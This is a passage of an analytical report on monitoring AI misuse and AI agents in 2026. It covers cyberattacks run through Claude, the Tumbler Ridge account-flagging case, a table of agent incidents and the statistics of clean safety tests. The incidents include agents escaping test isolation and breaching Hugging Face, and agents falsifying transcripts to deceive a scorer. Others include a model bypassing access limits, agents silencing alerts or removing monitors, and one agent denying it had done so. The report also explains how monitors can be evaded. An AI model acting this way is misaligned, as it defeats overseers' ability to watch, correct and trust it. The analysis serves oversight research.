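The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people mainly approved each next phase. Anthropic eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, and spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. By then a handful of intrusions had succeeded.

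Monitoring caught this serious case, but late. At its peak, the operation sent several requests per second, faster than any human could. If that volume helped reveal it, an attacker who sent requests more slowly would be harder to detect.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later operation in which Chinese-speaking operators targeted about 50 organisations. A lead agent divided the work among many others, and the group saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so each session could resume where an earlier one had stopped. The operators took student data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates, which suggests that spreading an attack over many sessions no longer requires a state's resources.

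Other attackers in the same report hid behind other people's accounts by stealing API keys, the codes that let a company's software use a model at the company's expense. One activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended with that of the rightful owners. This undermines grouping by account, because one offender's messages are spread over several accounts and mixed with innocent customers' work.

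Sometimes the deciding evidence is about the institution behind a request. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* reports that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic accepted that such work could lead to vaccines, but it was more suspicious because the application implied that the researchers were civilians while placing the work at a military institute. A filter that checked only for dangerous laboratory methods would not have distinguished this proposal from the same one submitted by a public health agency.

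These cases are evidence against the claim that monitoring catches only trivial harms. They don't show what share of grave misuse it catches, because the report covers only operations that Anthropic found. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. It says safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks, which may explain the result, but misuse may also have gone undetected.

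### Monitoring across requests and accounts

A developer can connect scattered requests only if it keeps them, but many business customers want zero data retention, meaning that their requests are deleted immediately. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that immediate deletion prevents the company from recognising misuse spread across sessions and accounts. Anthropic therefore kept data for 30 days, starting with Claude Fable 5.

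Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic made a case for storing data for a "meaningful period of time" but not for 30 days in particular. The length matters because a 30-day window holds at most three questions from someone who asks one a fortnight, so a patient weapon builder could wait until the earlier ones are deleted.

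Many regulated companies could not accept any data retention by Anthropic. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta of a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage. Automated software examines a rolling window of traffic there, though Help Net Security notes that Anthropic has not said how long the window is. When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) says these cases contain no prompts or replies. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, they list the harm category and the flagged transcripts, which the customer's staff review before reporting back to Anthropic.

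This gives the review to people who know which work the company has authorised, and that knowledge settled most of Snowflake's cases. It also requires the customer to staff the queue. Abdullahi gives the response time as seven calendar days, but one of the thefts in Anthropic's September report took only hours from first access to bulk copying of data. For an attack that fast, the review would mostly help to limit later damage. If an attacker had keys from several companies, each security team would see only part of the evidence. Anthropic might still notice a connection, because it receives information about the cases, though not their content.

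Some activity is outside the system. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that coverage on Anthropic's platform applies to requests through the Messages API, the standard channel for sending text to the model. Abdullahi lists exclusions including uploaded files, the results of batch jobs and the session data of agents that Anthropic hosts. Even a good detector would miss a harm that appeared only in those places, because nobody would be checking them.

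OpenAI has tested a similar system with early customers. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company says that risks often emerge over time rather than in a single prompt and reply. The system sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without revealing the conversation, so OpenAI learns of a warning even if the customer ignores it. Both companies have accepted one of the critics' points, that scoring each exchange separately is inadequate for some of the most sophisticated misuse.

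### The account flagged before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, including six children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's misuse detection systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. The company banned the account but did not tell the police.

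About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had concluded that the account did not meet its standard, which *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

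Survivors and victims' families dispute this version. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. Complaints filed in September allege that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled the investigators. The allegations remain unproven, and OpenAI denies that the head of that team took part in the decision or that political or public relations considerations played any role.

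The remedy depends on who is right. If OpenAI is right, its reviewers applied a rule that demanded too much evidence, and the company needed a better rule. If the plaintiffs are right, investigators recognised the danger but their superiors stopped them from acting, so the company needed to change who makes the decision. A more sensitive classifier would not have changed the decision about the user's first account in either case.

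Van Rootselaar opened a second account after the ban, and OpenAI says it did not know about it until after the shooting. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* summarises an investigation by Mother Jones, which reported that she had discussed attacking a well-known shopping mall on the first account. On the second, ChatGPT reportedly advised her to avoid further flags by presenting violence as fiction and leaving out real places. If so, she needed no skill of her own to evade detection. The advice fits Karne's results on indirect wording.

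Outsiders may be able to check that report. On 3 December, a U.S. judge ordered the release of the logs, with limited redactions for material such as advice on making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. It said in a letter to Canada's AI minister that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the company would refer the June 2025 account under its new rules. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases.

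The minister went further and asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Counting the old cases that qualify under the new rule could also show how many the old rule had held back, although the count would not cover cases the classifier never flagged. By April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to the company's protocols and was preparing a report (meadowlakeNOW, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*).

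Looser criteria for reporting users to the police lead to more false alarms, which can bring officers to the homes of harmless people. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 accounts banned for violent content, ten belong to people who will attack someone. If reviewers identify nine of the ten but wrongly judge 5% of the others to be dangerous, the police receive about 509 reports, of which about 500 concern people who would not have hurt anyone.

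TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* collects several objections to more reporting. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, thinks current technology can't reliably tell a novelist or a scientist from someone planning a crime, and that only a pattern of behaviour across sessions can reveal a credible threat. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma warns that monitoring could unfairly single out minority groups. She also notes that therapists, who must warn potential victims, have professional training and legal standards that AI companies lack. People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect it to inform the police.

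These are good reasons to be careful with referrals, but they are a weaker defence of what happened after the ban. OpenAI had already judged the user dangerous enough to exclude, and looking for a second account would not have required it to report anyone. The company now says it has improved its detection of people who return after a ban.

Nobody can know whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting, and we can't tell from one case how often such failures occur. The case does support the critics' view that a grave harm can pass through a developer's checks. But it fits poorly with their usual explanation that the tools are tuned to trivial harms, since the detector flagged the first account for violent content.

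### Failures that nobody listed

All these systems look for misuse that somebody has described in advance. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that starts from the user's reaction instead. A reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering, reads past conversations and looks for signs that the user's mood got worse. It then assesses whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and scores the problem's severity from 0 to 7. Models then group similar problems to reveal common patterns.

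Conversations in which the mood deteriorated were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. One user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, which could have meant either certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT chose whole rows without asking, and the user lost data. A reviewer would have struggled to recognise the mistake before the user complained. In another conversation, ChatGPT kept promising for hours to deliver work it could not do in the background.

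Sheahan checked the method by comparing three generations of ChatGPT's models, and it found differences that users had already noticed, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone. More capable judging models found more of the real problems in a test set and gave severity scores closer to those of human experts. But OpenAI had deliberately made problems more common in the test set than in normal use, so precision on real traffic would probably be lower.

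A factor of two is useful for deciding where to look first, but a search confined to these conversations could still miss most violations. If the mood deteriorates in 5% of conversations, and 4% of those contain a violation compared with 2% of the rest, then fewer than one violation in ten occurs where the mood deteriorated. (These percentages are invented; only the factor of two comes from Sheahan.)

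The method's weakness matters most for deliberate misuse. A user who wants to poison someone and gets a helpful answer has no reason to become upset. Sheahan describes a user who asked ChatGPT to polish a plea for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The system flagged the conversation only because the plea itself sounded distressed, and Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch". The analysis also covers only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and a person planning a crime can opt out.

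## Monitoring of AI agents: the incidents of 2026

AI agents can do damage that no user asked for, so developers also monitor agents doing ordinary work. In March 2026 OpenAI published figures on the coding agents its employees use. Its monitors covered 99.9% of these agents' traffic, or tens of millions of trajectories. A trajectory is the whole sequence of steps an agent takes on a task. The monitors raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level.

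That is at most one moderate alert per 10,000 trajectories. But the 99.9% is a share of internal coding traffic, the sessions in which employees give agents programming tasks. It excludes what OpenAI's agents do while the company is training them or testing their abilities. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring of agents had concentrated on internal coding rather than research.

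Suppose a company's agents produce 20 million coding trajectories and 5 million research trajectories, and its monitors read 99.9% of the coding trajectories and 40% of the research trajectories. They cover about 88% of the total, but the company can truthfully publish the 99.9% figure for coding. If the most dangerous experiments are among the 3 million unmonitored research trajectories, readers can learn almost nothing about them from the published figure.

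Even within the coding traffic, the absence of top-level alerts may mean that nothing serious happened, or that the monitor missed a serious incident or rated it too low.

### The known incidents

The incidents below all became public between July and October 2026.

| Incident | Date of the act | Date found | Who found it | Did a monitor cover it? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into outside organisations during tests | From April | Disclosed 30 July | Unclear; Anthropic disclosed it | Unclear | Three organisations breached; a malicious package ran on 15 systems |
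| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | OpenAI, in a later review | Apparently not | Access to some private files |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model oversteps its limits in internal use | Before 20 July | Before 20 July | OpenAI | Yes, but not whole trajectories | Results published outside the company |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July (disclosure of the intrusion), 20 July (link to OpenAI) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Security tools did, reasoning monitors did not | Code run on 41 servers, credentials and four private code repositories taken |
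| GPT-5.6 Sol acts outside a UK test range | By 28 July | 28 July | UK AI Security Institute | Yes | None known |
| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki | Before September | Published 4 September | Outside researchers | Unclear | About 17,000 unwanted posts |
| OpenAI agent in training reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September | About 15 minutes later | OpenAI's monitor | Yes | Unauthorised outside contact |
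| GPT-6.1 Sol agent silences safety alerts | 3 October | By 20 October | OpenAI | Yes | Security staff stopped receiving one system's alerts |
| GPT-6 Astra agent removes a monitor from a program | 6 October | 6 October | OpenAI | Yes | A program lost its monitor |

OpenAI appears most often in the table, partly because it has published the most detail. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes the Anthropic cases, which involved misconfigured tests going back to April. The delay of up to three months suggests that nobody was watching those tests closely, but outsiders cannot rule out that somebody saw a warning and misread it.

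The British case is the clearest success for monitoring. According to OpenAI, the AI Security Institute found the activity after its security monitoring detected an unusual transfer of data. The model had used real outside accounts and services that the task did not require. Monitoring for unusual network traffic doesn't require a harm category for "agent leaves the test", which may make it better at detecting new kinds of misbehaviour.

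### Hugging Face: an unwatched test

The most serious of these incidents began when OpenAI was testing agents' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit a software vulnerability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they improvised a message board, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

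OpenAI had switched off its cyber safety classifiers for the test. This was reasonable in itself, since a filter that blocks hacking would also have blocked the assigned tasks. But OpenAI also has monitors that read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, for signs that it is cheating or exceeding its permissions. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that these monitors did not run on the tests involved, and estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

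That estimate is plausible because some agents wrote openly that their actions were probably unauthorised. But it may be too favourable, because OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors' recall on the kinds of behaviour involved. A good result on the same incident therefore partly reflects those improvements, and does not show how quickly the monitors of early July would have reacted or how the current ones would handle an unfamiliar attack.

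Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI checking part of this account. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. They had some 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning, too much to read in the time, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose which dates they could investigate and could redact non-public information. They did not examine how OpenAI had detected or investigated the attack, so no one has independently confirmed OpenAI's estimate of a day's warning.

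They also found that agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though only on a small scale. The agents wrongly believed that the test's scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they were trying to deceive it. Whatever the agents' motive, a falsified transcript can mislead any monitor that reads it, even one with good judgement.

### Warnings before the breach

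The missing monitors are only half of the explanation, because other tools and people at OpenAI had noticed the agents weeks earlier.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know the significance of this activity |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
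| 5 July | An alert followed the collapse of a service that the agents had overloaded | Staff took the service offline and tightened access; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

The detector worked on 27 June and the responders correctly identified what was happening, but failures followed. The on-call staff may not have recognised how dangerous the behaviour was, or they may have had no rule requiring them to stop the run. According to OpenAI, responders had linked the message board to the test by 27 June, but the leaders in charge of incident response a week later were unaware of its existence or significance.

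Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, and nine days after the breach began, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

Two failures led to this attack. Nobody had applied the reasoning monitors to the tests, and the people who received the security alerts did not stop the agents. Neither failure happened because a detector was tuned to trivial harms. The network scan was a serious signal, and a working tool correctly flagged it. Grave harm did get past the checks, as critics say, but a more sensitive classifier on internal coding traffic would not have helped.

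OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra-class models, the requirement also covers all other tool use. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

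### Steps that look harmless one at a time

OpenAI's long-horizon model, by contrast, misbehaved while the company was watching. The model was built to work alone for long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened during limited internal use. In one case, the model was working on a benchmark that involved improving the training of a small language model. It had been told to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat application, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing website. The model bypassed the restrictions on outside access and posted them on GitHub.

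OpenAI withdrew the post quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. The harm was slight but impossible to reverse, which would matter a great deal if an agent published something dangerous.

Programming agents routinely post code on GitHub, so a monitor that checks only that step has no basis for flagging it as a violation of an earlier instruction. OpenAI also describes a case in which a scanner blocked the model's attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions. The model then continued through steps that could each look acceptable but together served the same purpose. OpenAI concluded that checking individual actions was no longer enough.

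There is a statistical reason as well. Suppose one trajectory in 10,000 involves an agent trying to exceed its permissions, and certain steps, such as listing the files in an unfamiliar folder, are twice as common in those trajectories as in ordinary ones. Each such step doubles the odds of misbehaviour:

odds after n steps = (1/9,999) × 2ⁿ

After one step the probability is only about 1 in 5,000, too low to flag at any sensible threshold. After ten steps it is about 9%, and after fifteen about 77%. A monitor that scores each step separately discards this accumulating evidence. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but an innocent agent that lists one folder will probably list others, so real evidence builds up more slowly.

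The new monitor reads the agent's trajectory as it develops and can pause the session. It then alerts the user, who reviews what happened and may let the agent continue. This leaves the decision to someone who knows what the task was supposed to involve but also wants it finished.

Even a monitor that reads a whole trajectory can miss a plan spread across several. On the Hugging Face message board, one agent coordinated much of the activity by assigning work to others, which passed parts of it on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 trajectories at random and found that nine contained work from this agent, received directly or through intermediaries. A monitor reading one of those nine might see only a small technical job. To detect the larger plan, a developer would have to connect trajectories from supposedly separate runs, much as grouping flags by account helps detect human misuse. Connecting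 them might not have been necessary in this incident, since many agents wrote about the attack in their own reasoning.

### The replay, and who decides what is severe

OpenAI has some evidence that the new monitor catches the most serious misbehaviour. It recreated a small set of internal tasks on which the long-horizon model had misbehaved and reran them with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The critics would predict the reverse. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

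The replay is weak evidence, however. OpenAI doesn't report the number of tasks or the share of misbehaviour caught, and it chose tasks whose failures it already knew about. Because of chance variation and imperfect reconstruction, the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. OpenAI was also grading what its own system had missed.

The severity grades are debatable. In one of the low-severity cases, the model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out. The blogger thezvi objected that the timeout had limited the damage. OpenAI's label is fair if severity means the damage that occurred, but it seems too low if severity means the damage the action would normally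 do. In that case, a monitor that misses such actions is less reassuring.

Thezvi also complained that OpenAI never explained why the earlier system caught the behaviour only after the fact. Much of the reason is probably that the system judged actions, which OpenAI later changed to judging trajectories. The long-horizon incidents are therefore the table's best example of a tool that ran but did not trigger in time.

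The same question about severity arose in a more serious form on 20 September, when an agent in training, while trying to find out who wrote a blog post, reached an outside chatbot it was not supposed to have access to. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI then found similar cases, and that its monitor had not given all of them the expected severity. Some cases were assessed as failed attempts to get out of the isolated environment because the agent had not obtained the information it wanted, although its requests had reached outside services.

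This was a failure to recognise what a flag meant. An agent's escape from its test environment shows that the barrier doesn't hold, even if the agent finds nothing useful. Rating the case by its result makes a near miss look unimportant, and the next agent to use the same gap may do something more harmful than look for a blogger's name.

### Fast detection and slow action

OpenAI's monitor flagged the September incident about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run stopped only after about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax. If responders had applied the 30-minute rule from the start of the review, the agent would have stopped within 50 minutes. The rule covers only the most severe alerts, so either the alert was rated too low to trigger it or people did not follow it in time. Either way, the delay came after detection.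 In response, OpenAI suspended training of its most advanced models, revised its intervention procedures, and added two independent blocks, either of which should be enough to stop this kind of access.

OpenAI was slow to detect and report the Medicare incident. On 18 June, an agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to the Australian portal and opened public files and some private ones. OpenAI found out 54 days later, while reviewing its models' past activity, and took another 30 days to inform the Australian government. The authorities said that the agent had not accessed individuals' personal data and that the portal handles no medical records or individual payments.

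The first delay suggests that nobody was monitoring this activity as it happened. A better detector might have found the case sooner, but only if OpenAI had been running one on this activity. The second delay was a failure to act promptly on a known incident, and the Australian authorities could hardly check their systems for damage until somebody told them about it.

### Agents that weakened the monitoring

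In October, agents interfered with monitoring while doing routine programming for OpenAI employees. In the 3 October case, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was building test tasks from employees' feedback on Slack, with instructions not to post messages there while searching. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that the agent first concluded, correctly, that this rule did not apply to automatic safety alerts. It then reversed that conclusion and had the alerts silenced. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received them.

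Three days later a GPT-6 Astra agent was adapting a program to match another one. It removed the program's monitor and a test that required the monitor to be present. When the user asked directly whether it had done this, it said it had not. Astra had earlier been told never to disable the monitor, but it weakened the requirement when it handed the work to a second agent. A check of only the second agent's trajectory would have missed the original prohibition.

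Reports differ on what the agents disabled. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) says the Astra agent removed its own monitor. According to Arab 48's *وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يحذف نظام مراقبة ثم ينكر ذلك* (2026), Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, disputes this, saying the agents changed monitoring in the code they were editing and were still monitored themselves. He says switching off the monitor on OpenAI's own coding tool would be much harder, but he still finds the agents' willingness to weaken monitoring worrying.

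If Williams is right, monitoring of the agents worked at least once. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) says OpenAI discovered the Astra case on 6 October, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* gives the same date for the act. Discovery on the same day would be much faster than the nine days at Hugging Face. For the Sol case, the reports give the date of the act but not of its discovery, so it is certain only that OpenAI knew by 20 October, when it published both cases.

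The tools did not prevent either change. OpenAI already required a second model, Auto-Review, to check its internal coding agents and block attempts to get around security measures. It has now given Auto-Review specific instructions about monitoring, which suggests that the old ones were too general to catch the problem. Neither run stopped automatically, and neither case received the highest severity rating, P0, the only one that immediately pages the security team.

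Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* notes that both incidents happened during internal tasks and led to no intrusion into anyone else's systems. A rating below P0 is defensible on direct harm alone, but the harm from disabled monitoring comes later, when something else goes wrong and nobody is alerted. The Sol agent had created a situation in which a tool detects a harm and nobody acts, and a severity scale based on immediate damage will tend to underrate that.

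OpenAI also found several cases in which a monitored agent started software with monitoring switched off. This complicates the March figure of 99.9%, since an agent can count as monitored while the software it starts runs unmonitored. OpenAI plans to require a documented argument that monitoring is adequate for each category of workload, and to automatically shut down any workload that falls short.

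OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour. The agents may have taken ordinary instructions too literally, or they may tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify it. OpenAI plans to compare their behaviour in matched tests and examine their internal activations. The explanation affects how much anyone can infer from a lack of alerts. Agents that are too literal would remove monitors more or less by accident, whereas agents that tend to evade monitoring would be most likely to remove them when they had something to hide. Williams says OpenAI has not seen a model remove monitoring while openly stating an intention to act against human goals.

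### Incidents that nobody has found

A table of incidents includes only those that someone discovered, and several of these came to light through luck or outside help. The long-horizon model revealed one breach of its limits by publishing its work. Thezvi points out that a model might also escape for reasons that wouldn't lead it to publish anything, and then nobody would hear about it. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective documented the posts on the German wiki, a site for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. This implies that OpenAI already knew, so it may have failed to report the episode rather than to detect it.

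Detection delays can mislead for the same reason. The September and October incidents were found much faster than the Medicare breach, probably in part because monitoring was wider. But any recent incident that is already known must have been found quickly. A case from 20 September that took as long to find as the Medicare breach would have surfaced only in mid-November, well after OpenAI published the October cases.

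The total number of incidents is unknown. Mother Jones, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors or other safeguards. Most are not public, and none of the undisclosed incidents is known to have caused tangible harm. A harm rate can't be calculated from this number because the companies deliberately provoke such behaviour in safety tests and have not published how many trials they ran. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major companies and wants developers to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

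A fall in flags is also hard to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this to better alignment, and it may be right. However, Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's own evaluations found that Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models. If the monitor depended on that reasoning, some of the fall could come from misbehaviour it no longer detects. Separating the two explanations would require measuring the monitor's recall on Astra using misbehaviour identified by other means.

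## What a clean test shows about a rare harm

If a developer tests a model and sees no harmful output, the true harm rate may be zero, or it may be low enough that the test missed every failure by chance. Statisticians can calculate which harm rates a clean result makes implausible. Such a result is reassuring about common harms but is much weaker evidence about rare ones.

### The rule of three

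Suppose that every trial has the same probability p of a harmful result and that the trials are independent. One trial is clean with probability 1 − p, two in a row with probability (1 − p)², and n in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest harm rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of n patients has a complication, doctors can be 95% confident that the risk is at most 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical article. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to reports on keyhole surgery in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel. The upper limits ranged from four in 1,000 operations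 to 12 in 100, so the absence of these harms in a small series was poor evidence of safety.

AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 test prompts that ask for harmful content. If a model gives no harmful replies, the upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. A model with a true rate of one in 10,000 would still get a clean result 94.9% of the time (0.9999⁵²⁰ = 0.949). Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this chance of a clean result the probability of false certification. The table gives it for tests of four sizes.

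| True harm rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The upper limit is a pessimistic bound, not a best guess. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, show that the rule agrees with a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. That is a strange assumption about a model trained to refuse harmful requests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using whatever else is known about the risk, and warns that cautious upper limits can backfire in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several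 limits compounds the pessimism. If a model has clean results in ten categories with 520 trials each, averaging the ten limits gives 0.57%, while pooling all 5,200 trials gives a limit of 0.06% on the average rate.

The rule can also understate the risk, because it assumes that the tester recognises every harmful result. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking first how thoroughly a study looked for harm. If a scoring program detects only half of the harmful replies, the limit for 520 clean trials doubles to about 1.1%. OpenAI Moderation detected 13 of the 48 successful attacks in the comparison by Wan and colleagues, and at that detection rate the limit would be about 2.1%.

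### How much a clean result should change a belief

Kaur asks how far a clean result should move someone who is unsure whether a model is safe. The calculation compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the model has an unacceptable harm rate p. Under the second, it has a lower rate rp, where r is usually 0.5 because, according to Kaur, a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

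Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

The new odds that the model is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. With 520 prompts and an unacceptable rate of 1%, Λ is about 0.07, so a starting probability of 50% falls to 7%. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, Λ is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. At 0.01%, it stays above 49%.

The same formula gives the number of prompts needed to reduce the odds to a chosen fraction τ of their earlier value:

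n ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

The next table shows some of Kaur's results, together with the sample sizes that keep false certification below 5%.

| Aim of the test | Rate 1% | Rate 0.1% | Rate 0.01% | Rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
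| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The choice of row depends on how bad a mistake would be. If L is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay, and O is the starting odds, Kaur sets τ = 1/(L × O). A regulator who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a delay therefore needs the last row. If an unsafe release were 10,000 times as bad, the regulator would need only twice as many prompts, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of L. But if the harm were ten times rarer, the regulator would need ten times as many prompts.

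Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" as the most that one result can shift a belief under a fixed testing budget. Assuming a limit of 100,000 independent trials, Kaur calculates that a clean result cannot halve the odds if the unacceptable rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms rarer than that, Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

That boundary is less firm than the word "impossibility" in Kaur's theorem suggests. With ten million independent trials, it would fall to about one in seven million. It also depends on comparing the model with one that is half as harmful. If the alternative is a model that never produces the harm, about 69,000 clean trials, which is within Kaur's budget, are enough to halve the odds that the tested model produces it at a rate of one in 100,000. A large company can probably afford millions of model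 replies, but it would struggle to write millions of prompts that test different things.

### A clean result compared with one failure

A single failure in a test is also evidence about the harm rate, and Kaur calculates when it is stronger evidence than a clean result. For n prompts, the two are equally strong at a rate of about

p = ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

With 520 prompts and r = 0.5, the crossing rate is 0.13%, or one in 750. Below that rate, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. At 0.1%, for example, a failure multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 1.54, and a clean result multiplies them by 0.77. Above that rate, a clean result is stronger evidence, and Kaur points out that at 1% it carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a failure.

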